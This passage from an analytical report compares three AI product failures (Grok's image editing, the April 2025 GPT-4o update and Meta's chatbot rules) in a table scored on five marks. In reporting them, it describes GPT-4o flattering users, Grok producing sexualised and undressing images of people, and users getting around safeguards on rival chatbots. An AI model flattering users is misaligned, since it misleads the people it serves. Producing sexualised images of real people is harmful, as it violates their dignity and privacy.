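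No comparable leak has revealed the rules at Meta's rivals. Their rules may be stricter or equally bad, and some companies may have no detailed rules. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had failed to assess the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. The investigation involves a different product, and Ofcom has made no finding, so it is weak evidence that Meta's safety failures recur.

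### The five marks in each case

Grok's image editing is the best-supported case for a company-specific failure, mainly because journalists put the same requests to its rivals. Meta's decision is better documented, but there is no equivalent comparison with other companies. OpenAI's decision clearly caused the sudden change in April 2025, although a common training method explains why the model was already prone to flattery.

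| Mark | Grok's image editing | GPT-4o update | Meta's chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision before the failure | Partly. xAI launched without a completed privacy assessment. Missing: a record of who chose the limits and why | Yes. OpenAI admits that it launched despite testers' doubts. Missing: the internal messages | Yes. Meta confirmed the written rules. Missing: a full record of Zuckerberg's decisions |
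| Peers behaved differently | Yes for plain requests, though users could get around the safeguards on ChatGPT and Gemini | Unknown. Missing: the same prompts sent to rivals that week | Unknown. Missing: rivals' rules and comparable tests on minors' accounts |
| Failure stopped after a change of course | Only partly. Reuters still got sexualised images. Missing: a later count using CCDH's method | Yes for the sudden increase in flattery, but the restored model still had serious problems | Unknown. Missing: independent tests before and after the changes |
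| Similar failures recurred | Yes. Grok had undressed people in photos in May 2025, and xAI had other release failures that year | Unclear. Lawsuits allege earlier problems with GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2 did much better | Weak. The tests and the leaked document may reflect the same rules |
| No shared cause explains it | Mostly. The technology is common, but rivals refused the same requests | No. Training on human preferences encourages flattery at several companies | Partly. Companion products share a commercial pressure. Missing: evidence on whether rivals approved similar rules |
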